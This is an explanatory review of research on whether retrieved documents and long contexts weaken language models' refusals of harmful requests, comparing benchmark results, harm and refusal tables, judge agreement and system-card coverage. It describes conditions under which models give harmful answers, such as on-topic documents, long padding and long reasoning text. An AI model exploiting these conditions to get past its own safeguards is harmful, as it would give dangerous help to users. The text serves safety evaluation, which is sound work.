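They then measured two things. Accuracy is the share of answers that conveyed the specific content of a reference answer, such as a named substance or a workable step. Judged harm is the share that at least two of three safety filters labelled unsafe. The accuracy figures were:

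| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An oracle document made every model much more likely to give the harmful answer. Differences in reading ability do not explain why some models were safer. The models that did best on harmless questions with an oracle document tended to give fewer correct answers to the harmful ones, although five models are too few to establish a trend. Phi-4, the best reader of the five, had the lowest accuracy on harmful questions with an oracle document.

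Judged harm was also highest with the oracle document for all five models, and lowest with random documents. With on-topic documents, harm was at or below the no-document level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. It was slightly above that level for Phi, whose rates were very low throughout, and clearly above it for Qwen.

The filters flagged fewer answers than the accuracy figures would suggest. Some accurate answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and others gave the content but added that it was for educational purposes only. The filters also disagreed with each other fairly often. A low harm rate therefore doesn't mean that the model withheld the information.

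Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that their results, except those for Qwen, do not support the idea that on-topic text brings out a model's own harmful knowledge. But they compared on-topic documents with no documents, and the instruction also changed between the two conditions. Telling a model to use only the documents should by itself reduce the number of harmful answers when the documents don't contain such answers.

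Comparing on-topic with random documents avoids that problem. The instruction was the same and neither set was supposed to contain the answer, so a model that followed the instruction should have scored close to zero with both. Accuracy across the five models averaged 12.4% with on-topic documents and 1.7% with random ones. The models conveyed the harmful content about seven times as often with on-topic documents, and all five showed a difference in this direction.

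Qwen's answers to a question about dispersing a chemical agent show how this can happen. With on-topic documents, the model wrote that they did not contain the details, but then listed considerations anyway. With random documents, it also wrote that the details were missing, but it did not add a list.

The comparison is weakened by the possibility that the on-topic documents contained fragments of the answers. A language model had checked that they did not "directly and substantially" answer the question, but a response could pass the accuracy test with a single correct name or step. Some of the 12.4% may therefore have come from the documents. It would take many such cases to remove a sevenfold difference, but without a stricter check it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the models' own knowledge.

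### Do the two studies agree?

One study found that pages opposing the harmful behaviour raised harm on average, while the other found that on-topic documents without the answer mostly did not. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from which models each study tested.

Three models appear in both studies. Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages raised average harm by 0.93 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The changes for Llama-3.1-8B (0.17) and Gemma-3-12B (−0.05) were too small to distinguish from zero. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that on-topic documents raised harm for Qwen, but they found no rise for Llama or Gemma. Qwen models made up half of the first study's sample and a fifth of the second's. In the first study, warning pages raised harm by an average of 0.70 points for the four Qwen models, compared with 0.20 for the four models from other families.

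The agreement isn't complete. Pages one step from outright opposition on the scale, which discussed the subject without providing what the request asked for, raised harm by about 0.4 points for both Llama and Gemma. This may be because Nawal and colleagues asked for an answer "based on the content", which lets the model draw more on its own knowledge than an instruction to use nothing else would.

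The figures for the four Qwen models also need some caution, because in each case the confidence interval that Nawal and colleagues report for the effect of fetching a relevant page lies entirely below the difference between their reported averages. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rise between the averages is 1.28, but the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.05. The two calculations may have used different baselines or different subsets of requests. Going by the midpoints of the intervals, the average rise over all eight models would be about 0.64 instead of 0.86, and the rise with warning pages about 0.26 instead of 0.45. The first effect would still be clear in every model and, as Nawal and colleagues report, the second would be clear in five of the eight.

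The comparison between stances is also limited because warning pages and enabling pages can differ in length, authority and the number of words they share with the request. Nawal and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat stance as the only possible cause. Some disapproving pages also contain operational detail, such as a warning that explains exactly how a fraud works, so they don't test the effect of a warning alone. This overlap was a common reason for disagreement between the human raters who checked the labels.

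Both studies mostly used small open models. Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages had an effect in the same direction in six closed models, but it was much smaller in most of them.

### Did the models refuse or just have nothing to say?

In both studies, responses were safest when the retrieved text was unrelated to the request. This may simply be because a model instructed to answer from documents about gardening will find no information about explosives in them.

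*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Fasolino asked Llama 3.1 8B harmless factual questions, such as which team a football player plays for, and supplied three true but off-topic passages with each. He told the model to answer only from the passages or say that there was not enough information. It declined in all 147 runs. Without any passages, and with permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 84% correctly. If the model also failed to explain how to make a weapon under the first set of conditions, that would be little evidence of caution.

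The same thing probably happened with the random documents in the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, who gave a similar instruction and found more refusals for lack of information in that condition. Their study shows that models give few harmful answers when told to stick to unrelated text, but it hardly tested whether unrelated text weakens the models' willingness to refuse.

It could also affect the off-topic result of Nawal and colleagues, who asked for an answer based on the page. Gemma's average harm fell from 2.02 with no page to 1.36 with an off-topic one, which looks more like a failure to answer than better judgement. The copyright requests could also mask a rise in harm on the other requests. They made up a quarter of the total, and a model can't easily reproduce a song from a page about malware. If their scores had dropped by a full point, the other requests would have had to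 rise by about 0.2 points to give the reported average. That would be a real effect of off-topic text, but small compared with the rise of about 1.1 points that relevant pages produced for the same requests.

Fortunately, one of their side experiments avoids most of this problem. Six models first fetched an encyclopaedia article about bicycles. In the next turn they received the harmful request on its own, with no instruction to base the answer on the article, so they were free to use whatever they knew. Average harm was 1.74, while the same models had averaged 1.80 without any page. When the earlier page was an enabling one on the subject of the request, the figure was 2.66. (In that case the request did refer back to the page, so not all of the difference is due to the subject.)

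The bicycle result is better evidence for the topic view than the random documents are. The models had a tool, a retrieved page and no reason to respond that they lacked information, yet on average they were no more likely to help. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the mere presence of retrieved text changes a model's behaviour, at least for a single page and these models.

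### What this means for the amount of text

Neither study found that unrelated text raised average harm. In the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the most harmful condition, oracle, generally had the fewest documents. It always used one document, cut off at about 12,000 characters (some 3,000 tokens), while the on-topic and random conditions usually had three, each with the same limit. If the amount of text had been the main cause, one would expect the conditions with more documents to be more harmful.

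However, their random documents test the effect of length less well than this suggests, because many encyclopaedia articles are short. In the one example they print in full, the random set has about 8,300 characters, the oracle document 9,200 and the on-topic set 33,900. They conclude that long context alone was not enough to make the models unsafe, but a few thousand tokens is not long by current standards. Nawal and colleagues control for length better by using an unrelated article as long as the warning page, though only for single web pages and two models.

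Neither study properly tested the effect of adding more text on the *same* subject as the request. An and colleagues saw more unsafe answers when they added documents, but each document added both length and material about the harmful subject. Their result therefore fits the topic view even if length has no effect of its own. Ten relevant pages could still be worse than one, and in practice a retriever usually supplies several.

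Some evidence from much longer inputs also counts against the topic view. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) padded harmful agent tasks with either fiction or encyclopaedia text related to the category of harm. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction. This measure reflects competence as well as willingness, and the study excluded relevant text that might help with the task. Even so, if any text on a harmful subject reliably weakened safeguards, the encyclopaedia text should have had the larger effect.

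## The view that length itself weakens safeguards

If topic doesn't explain every result, the amount of text a model reads may matter more than its content. On this view, a few paragraphs about gardening would leave refusal intact, but several hundred pages would weaken it. This would especially affect coding assistants and other agents, which work with the longest inputs.

Part of the argument concerns how developers train and test their models. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *LongSafety* that safety tests typically consist of a single query of at most a few hundred words. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training also concentrates on short sequences, so a very long task is unlike anything the model was trained on. Neither group could inspect the training data of the commercial models it tested, so the claim about training is a reasonable guess.

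The rest of the case is about distance. As text accumulates, whatever came first may have less influence on what the model writes next.

### Why early text might lose influence

A language model uses its context through a mechanism called attention. For each new token it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more text leaves less for each token on average. If a model spread its attention evenly, an opening prompt of *P* tokens would receive this share after *t* further tokens:

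share = *P* / (*P* + *t*)

System instructions of 500 tokens would get half of the attention after 500 tokens of other text, 5% after 9,500 and 0.5% after 99,500.

Real models attend very unevenly, so the formula can't be used to predict how fast they lose track of a prompt. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this by giving small models two different prompts followed by identical text and comparing the models' internal activity at later points in that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as *t* to the power −0.55 to −0.7, so each tenfold increase in the amount of text cut it by a factor of about 3.5 to 5. Artificially increasing models' attention to an instruction made them follow it better, but they also began to repeat it in their answers.

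These measurements cover models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and about 2,000 tokens of text. Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the trace must eventually fall about as fast as 1/*t*, apart from logarithmic factors. However, this bound is uninformative at the lengths measured. Even a faint trace may be enough for a model to follow an instruction.

The effect of context length on refusal depends on which text is far from the answer. System instructions come at the start, so they lose attention as the context grows. The trained tendency to refuse is in the model's parameters and does not weaken in this way. In the RAG prompts that An and colleagues used, the question also comes right before the answer. Diluted attention could more plausibly weaken refusal when the harmful request is far back, for instance when a user describes a task and then attaches a long file.

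There is good evidence that models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) followed conversations over 50 turns and found that models became less likely to respect a constraint from the first turn, even when it was the only constraint. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that this drift need not keep getting worse, modeling it as a fluctuation that settles around a stable level.

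Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. Twelve models worked through a routine software-debugging session under eight formatting rules, some of them requirements and others prohibitions. In the plain version of the session, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but always included a required incident number. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. Not all the results fit this conclusion. Mistral obeyed three of the other four prohibitions at least 87% of the time, Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag from the start, and Gemma 4 broke hardly any rules.

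In another version, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The share of runs in which the model broke at least one rule rose by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage then replaced the descriptions with slightly longer ones about neutral monitoring tools. These accounted for 38% of the rise in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so most of the effect came from what the added text was about. This fits poorly with Gamage's explanation that the extra text draws attention away from the rules.

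None of these were safety rules. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points works like a ban on revealing passwords, but safety training separately teaches a model to keep secrets and doesn't teach it to avoid bullet points. The results are better evidence of how well a model follows a company's own rules than of how well it refuses to help with serious harm.

### Long documents on risky subjects

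The best-known evidence on refusal itself comes from the LongSafety benchmark, published in February 2025. Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers to search the web for documents about risky subjects and join those that fitted together into long texts. For each text, the workers wrote three instructions that might draw out an unsafe answer, and the researchers kept the most promising one. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, with an average of 5,424 words of context. The tasks include answering questions, summarising, rewriting and role-playing.

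The researchers tested 16 models of that period with and without the long text, using a judging system built on GPT-4o mini that agreed with human labels 92% of the time. Every model had a lower safety rate with the text. Here are six of them, with the average for all 16:

| Model | Instruction alone | With long text | With long text, estimated for one placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 87.6% |
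| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 55.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| Average of 16 models | 69.6% | 35.2% | 56.9% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, corrects for uneven scoring. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Cases without the text were scored on a single answer.

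Suppose a model answers safely with probability *p* in each placement, and the two results are independent. The long score is then *p*². A model that is safe 80% of the time would score 64%, an apparent loss of 16 points even if the long text had no effect. The last column corrects for this by taking the square root of each long score. Under these assumptions, the average loss falls from 34 points to about 13, and Mixtral's loss disappears.

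The two answers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a request that gets past a model in one placement is more likely to get past it in the other. The more often the two answers agree, the closer the true rate for one placement is to the published long score. The real loss therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

The scoring rule exaggerates the loss, but it can't account for all of it. The exaggeration is greatest when no case fails in both placements. The average safety rate over the two placements is then at its maximum, (1 + *J*)/2, where *J* is the published long score. For GPT-4o that gives 70.2%, still below the 73.7% for the instruction alone. Ten of the 16 models show a loss even under this extreme assumption, although for three of them it is only about a point. For Llama-3.1-8B it is at least 17 points.

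The short condition may also look safer than it should. About a quarter of the cases (361) ask for a summary or a rewrite, and some of these refer to an article that is missing when the instruction appears alone. A model that asks for the article gives a safe answer without refusing the request. Some categories are also debatable. For example, "sensitive topics" covers politics and religion, where a one-sided essay may be poor work but not dangerous.

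All the texts were also about risky subjects, so the headline figures can't separate the effect of length from that of topic.

A prompt telling models to put safety ahead of helpfulness recovered much of the loss, raising GPT-4o's score on long inputs from 40.4% to 95.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13.4% to 84.4%. The models could evidently still recognise most of the harmful requests among thousands of words, but without the prompt their tendency to act on that was too weak.

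### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

The LongSafety texts average about 7,000 tokens, which is short for an agent. Hadeliya and colleagues tested much longer contexts using AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text related to the category of harm, or descriptions of other tasks. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool to use, so that the models could do the work when there was no padding.

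The four models reacted very differently to random tokens placed after the task:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused more, going from about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40% at 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast refused less. It started at about 80%, but the abstract puts its rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, while the body of the paper calls it "half as high", which would be about 40%.
- GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. It could not handle 200,000 tokens of padding in this test, so its longest input had 150,000.
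- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less up to 50,000 tokens, then more as it approached its limit of 128,000.

Grok's result looks like what the length view predicts. However, its ability to do anything useful collapsed at the same time. Its score on harmless versions of the tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. Leaving aside partial credit for tasks that a model abandons midway, completed harm is roughly a product:

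completed harm = (1 − refusal rate) × success when not refusing

For Grok, the first factor rose from 0.2 to between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on which figure is right. The second fell so far that Grok's greater willingness did not lead it to complete more harmful tasks. This offers operators little reassurance, because a model that lost as much of its tendency to refuse but handled long inputs better would have completed more of the tasks.

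DeepSeek's results come closest to what we would expect if length itself weakened safeguards. Its performance on harmless tasks fell by only about 10 percentage points, and its harm score rose somewhat between 0 and 50,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues think its slightly lower refusal rate may explain the rise. The increase was small and did not last, but this is the only case in the study where more text went with more completed harm while the model still worked properly.

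An increase in refusals is also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% as its refusals increased. It refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though its abilities kept declining. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of these refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) supports this with a test in which five models answered harmless factual questions about a fictional world described in their context. The models recalled facts well up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Near a model's own limit, however, the rate of outright refusal to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%, which would count as a large gain in safety if safety were measured by refusals alone.

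GPT-4.1-nano and Grok kept more of their ability when random padding came before the task than when it came after. This fits the argument about distance, since padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the model acts on them. Lu and colleagues describe two cases in which a model complied when the harmful instruction came before a long text and declined when it came after, although they picked these cases as illustrations. An ordinary RAG prompt has the more favourable order, with the retrieved text before the request.

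The study's refusal curves come from random tokens, and no retriever would return 200,000 tokens of random text. The curves show how models behave under extreme conditions, but they are weak evidence about long stretches of ordinary documents or code. Some refusals may also have come from filters run by the companies that provided access to the models.

### Making the text longer without changing its subject

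To test the length view properly, one would put the same harmful request into more and more unrelated text and leave everything else alone. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, did this as a control for another experiment. They placed 100 openly harmful requests, one at a time, at random positions in unrelated books, and ended each input with the same neutral instruction to describe the procedure given in the text. For the short version they used the same request and instruction without the book. These are the shares of safe answers for some of the 15 models:

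| Model | No book | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |

This is the clearest evidence for an effect of length, because the request and the instruction were the same at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and the book was unrelated to the request at both lengths. The effect was small in most models. Six of the 15 still gave only safe answers at 64,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of the average loss. Most of the loss had appeared by 16,000 tokens, and quadrupling the text after that made little difference except in a few models. If safeguards weakened steadily as text got longer, one would expect a larger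 difference.

The true effect could be larger than the averages suggest. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it received the highest of five harm scores, so partial help counted as safe. Some safe answers may also have come from a model that never found the request in the book's text. When the researchers hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b carried out 95% of them without a book and 75% at 64,000 tokens.

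Lu and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping length constant and changing the subject. They took 400 LongSafety cases and replaced the original text with an equally long string of random words, or with text from a case about a different kind of harm. All four models they tested, two from the GPT-4o family and two from the Llama 3.1 family, were least safe with the original text. The two replacements gave similar results. Length can't explain why the models were less safe with the original text, so its subject must have contributed.

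Replacing the texts with random words made a clear difference to the GPT-4o models but a relatively minor one to the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B had become much less safe with the original texts in the main test, so random words must have made it much less safe too. This is hard to reconcile with the view that topic alone weakens safeguards. But it doesn't prove that length weakens them, because all the texts in this test were long, and text of any length might have had the same effect.

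Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length in a separate experiment with 200 of their longest cases. They cut each text into 100-word paragraphs, ranked these by relevance to the risky subject, and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. The safety of the GPT-4o models dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, while the Llama models became less safe as the text grew.

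In the GPT-4o models, a page of highly relevant text weakened safeguards about as much as many pages did. The Llama result supports the length view, but the longer versions also contained more relevant text in total. The added paragraphs were less relevant than those already there, so if topic alone mattered, the effect should have grown more slowly as text was added, but it could still have grown.

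Measurements inside models point to some effect of length as well. The padding that Pan and colleagues added had little effect, but *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) covers a much wider range of lengths in Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. As the reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the internal signal associated with refusal weakened for harmful requests and hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. Reasoning text is not the same as retrieved documents, though, and a weaker signal doesn't always lead to compliance. In the test by Fu and colleagues, GPT-oss-20b gave 99% safe answers to openly harmful requests at 64,000 tokens. (Attackers also exploit long contexts, but with text they have written for that purpose.)

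Topic has weakened safeguards more consistently than length has. With length held constant, on-topic text weakened safeguards most in all four models that Lu and colleagues tested, and in the two Qwen models that Nawal and colleagues tested in a similar way. Extra length on the same topic seriously weakened safeguards in one of 15 models and slightly weakened them in several others. Sensitivity to length seems to be a real weakness of particular models rather than a general effect of long inputs, at least up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, the evidence comes mostly from models that were already failing at harmless tasks.

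In practice, the length of a context and the amount of text in it about one subject usually grow together. An agent that has spent an hour on a subject has a context full of text about it, much of which the agent wrote itself. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of keeping such text, using GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 computer-security tasks. Each task had three stages, from analysing a flaw to exploiting it, and the model either started each stage afresh or kept its earlier work in context. The model refused 44 times when it started afresh and 41 times when it kept its earlier work, and its rate of correct refusals fell by 3.9 points. With one run of 50 tasks, differences of this size could easily be chance.

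Those totals combine refusals by the provider's safety filter and by the model itself. The filter accounted for 43 of the 44 refusals with a fresh start and 35 of the 41 with the earlier work, while the model's own refusals rose from one to six. Some of the model's additional refusals may have been for requests that the filter would otherwise have stopped first. If the longer context weakened either safeguard in this small test, it was the filter. Long inputs are a known problem for filters, and *LongGuard* (2026) examines that problem in detail.

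## The view that the loss is small in strong models and partly produced by the tests

Most of the large drops in refusal so far come from small open models. Some stronger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, held up well even with very long inputs. A sceptic can therefore accept the results for small models and still doubt that ordinary content does much to weaken safeguards in the models most people use. The measurements are also open to doubt, because some refusals have nothing to do with safety and the judges that score answers often disagree.

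### Six commercial models

Nawal and colleagues repeated two of their comparisons on six commercial models, using pages that warn against the harmful behaviour. The figures are changes in average harm on their scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Warning page, compared with no page | Fetching in the same turn as the request, compared with one turn earlier |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.07 | +0.26 |
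| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |

(The Claude model is 3.5 Sonnet in the first column and 3.7 Sonnet in the second.)

A warning page added less than a tenth of a point for GPT-4, Claude and o4-mini. It added an average of 0.45 points for the eight small open models, or about 0.26 going by the confidence intervals. Claude's rise came almost entirely from cybercrime requests, where it averaged 0.24 points. Over the 52 requests in that category, that totals about 12 points, the same as three requests going from full refusal to full compliance.

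Nawal and colleagues point out that these three models refused nearly everything to begin with. Without a page they averaged 1.00 (Claude), 1.08 (o4-mini) and 1.37 (GPT-4), against 1.80 for the open models. But this comparison makes the open models look worse than they were. Claude's average can't include copyright requests, because its score on those fell by 1.76 points with a warning page and so must have started at 2.76 or higher. The open models' average does include them. They make up a quarter of the requests and averaged 3.14, so without them the open models' starting point was

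(1.80 − 0.25 × 3.14) / 0.75 ≈ 1.35

This is about the same as GPT-4's 1.37, assuming that figure also leaves out copyright. So GPT-4 started out no safer than the open models, yet the warning pages hardly affected it. This supports the sceptic's view, since a low starting point can't explain why GPT-4 changed so little.

Excluding copyright requests also affects the claim that the effect appeared in all six commercial models. Nawal and colleagues excluded them because warning pages about copyright discuss enforcement rather than the requested work, and so are barely on topic. That is a sensible reason, but if copyright were included and each category weighted by its number of requests, the average change would be negative for Claude, DeepSeek and both Gemini models.

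The results in the second column also vary by model. Out of 274 requests, o4-mini gave eight harmful answers when it fetched the page in the same turn and five when it fetched the page earlier. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 33 and 12 out of 281, a difference that is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek gave more harmful answers when it fetched the page earlier.

These results don't show that commercial models are safe as a group. Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted to warning pages more strongly than the average open model, and DeepSeek's harm score on cybercrime requests rose by 0.94 points. The effect seems to depend on how the developer trained each model, and a company can't infer it from a model's price or general ability.

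The tests may also overstate how often a strong model would encounter such a page. In the main experiments, the prompt supplied the page or its address. Nawal and colleagues separately gave 11 models 296 harmful requests, with an instruction to consult the web and an optional tool for fetching pages. Depending on the model, the six open models tried to fetch a page for 5% to 85% of the requests, and the five commercial models for 1% (o4-mini) to 27% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). But the researchers recorded only whether a model called the tool. A model that didn't call it may have refused the request or answered from what it already knew.

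### What the 2026 system cards cover

Developers have since replaced all six models. The obvious place to look for newer results is the system card, the safety report a company publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on challenging prompts, harmful requests to agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection. No section title mentions comparing responses to the same harmful request with and without ordinary retrieved text, although the agent tests may well involve web pages or files.

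Anthropic's cards cover similar topics. In July 2026, Anthropic described testing Claude Opus 5 for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's latest models, which also includes influence campaigns and prompt injection under agent safety. These tests involve malicious users and text with hidden instructions. As described, none isolates the effect of ordinary content on refusal.

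The cards therefore don't support the claim that the loss is small in the newest models, and they don't contradict it either. They do give two reasons not to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve:

- Newer models don't always handle harmful requests better, even without documents. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
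- Text in the context still changes how these models treat such requests. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the responses of both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Instructions about safety are very different from an encyclopaedia article, but the result shows that training alone doesn't fix the models' behaviour.

Outside researchers risk being banned if they try to fill this gap. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models for that reason, since their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They ask researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. Until someone does, there will tend to be the least evidence about the most widely used models.

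### What a low rate can hide

A small change in percentage points can be a large change in proportion. In the tests by An and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to about 12.8% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to about 1.0%. The first increase is about 9 points and the second less than 1, but both rates grew by a factor of about 3.5. One reading is that documents weakened both models to a similar degree, and that the effect is harder to see in Claude because its rate started much lower.

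Whether a rise from 0.3% to 1% matters depends on the number of requests and on what they ask for. A service that received a million harmful requests would give about 7,000 more unsafe answers. A determined user can also try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 20 tries would be

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

which is about 6% for *p* = 0.3% and 18% for *p* = 1%. Attempts at the same question are not really independent, because a model that refuses once is likely to refuse again. But a user who tries different documents each time comes closer to this assumption. For poor financial advice an operator might accept these odds, and for help with a biological weapon it should not.

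A refusal rate near 100% can also hide a change completely. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards refused all requests in a test about evading biological screening. An early version without the separate safety classifiers rarely refused them, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

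Retrieved text did not cause this lapse, but a test of retrieval could miss a similar one. Someone testing only the finished product would have seen it refuse every time, even though the underlying model had almost stopped refusing. Tests of Anthropic's latest release could have the same problem. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added to Fable. In those two fields, Fable's refusals could show how well the whole product works without showing how often the model would refuse without the added safeguards.

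### Refusing and failing to find the answer

The other half of the sceptical case is about what the tests count, because models sometimes refuse for reasons other than unwillingness. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to sort refusals by reason, and its labels matched human annotators' 85% of the time. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents, and even more common with random ones.

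Phi-4's responses to a question about a violent crime show the difference. Without documents, it declined because the request was harmful, and it suggested contacting the authorities. With random documents, it declined because the documents were about gardening.

Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests without documents, all for safety reasons. With off-topic documents, it declines 60 for safety reasons and 35 because it can't find the answer. Counting refusals alone would show an improvement, from 90% to 95%.

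Even if the tester counts only the unwilling refusals, the fall from 90 to 60 may not be a loss of caution. A model may stop after reporting that the documents are irrelevant, even if it would otherwise have refused on safety grounds. To check, the tester would have to ask the question again with a document that contains the answer, as this benchmark's oracle condition does.

Refusal rates can also make a model look less safe than it is. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a fairly large number of responses that were neither refusals nor harmful. For example, when asked how to intercept other people's network traffic, Phi-4 warned that this was illegal and then explained how to protect a network against it. If researchers count every non-refusal as a failure, this answer counts against the model. Yu and colleagues' refusal rates for search agents may have the same problem.

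Gemma-7B is the best example of a model that seemed safe because it was bad at the task. In the study by An and colleagues, it was one of only three models whose safety hardly changed when they were given documents, and it was the second safest of the eleven models tested with documents. Its rate of unsafe answers fell slightly, from 3.4% to about 2.9%.

An and colleagues then gave all eleven models 445 harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma got 42.5% right, while the others got between 64% and 78%. Gemma declined to answer 22.2% of the questions, often responding that the paragraphs had no relevant information, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. A model that misses the answer to a harmless question will presumably miss the answer to a harmful one too.

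A rough correction shows how much this could matter. The median accuracy of the other ten models was about 66%. If Gemma had been as good at using documents, and its unsafe answers had risen in proportion, its rate would have been

2.9% × 66 / 42.5 ≈ 4.5%

This is higher than its rate without documents, so the apparent improvement becomes a loss. The assumption of proportional growth is crude, but Gemma's rate was 15.9% when the retrieved paragraphs did contain harmful material.

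In this case the flaw in the test hid harm, which is a problem for the sceptic's argument because it depends on such flaws exaggerating the loss. It also means that a company could switch to a model that reads documents better and get more unsafe answers, even if the new model is no less cautious. That outcome isn't inevitable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both the highest accuracy on the harmless questions and the lowest rate of unsafe answers with documents.

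### Judges that disagree

Researchers rarely read thousands of answers themselves. They use an LLM judge or a safety filter to score them, and the choice affects the result. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three filters on the same answers. These are the shares that each one labelled unsafe, averaged over all models and conditions:

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
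|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The filters flagged similar numbers of answers, but often not the same ones. ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud, probably because its four policies cover only dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material. Results from ShieldGemma alone would make it seem that retrieval hardly ever leads to help with fraud.

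The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels answers unsafe. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, a kappa of about 0.47 means they disagreed on roughly 14% of all answers. At least one flagged about 22%, and both flagged only about 9%.

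Disagreement on this scale makes any single rate of unsafe answers unreliable, but it doesn't by itself create a difference between two conditions. Let *p* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of unsafe answers that a judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

measured rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

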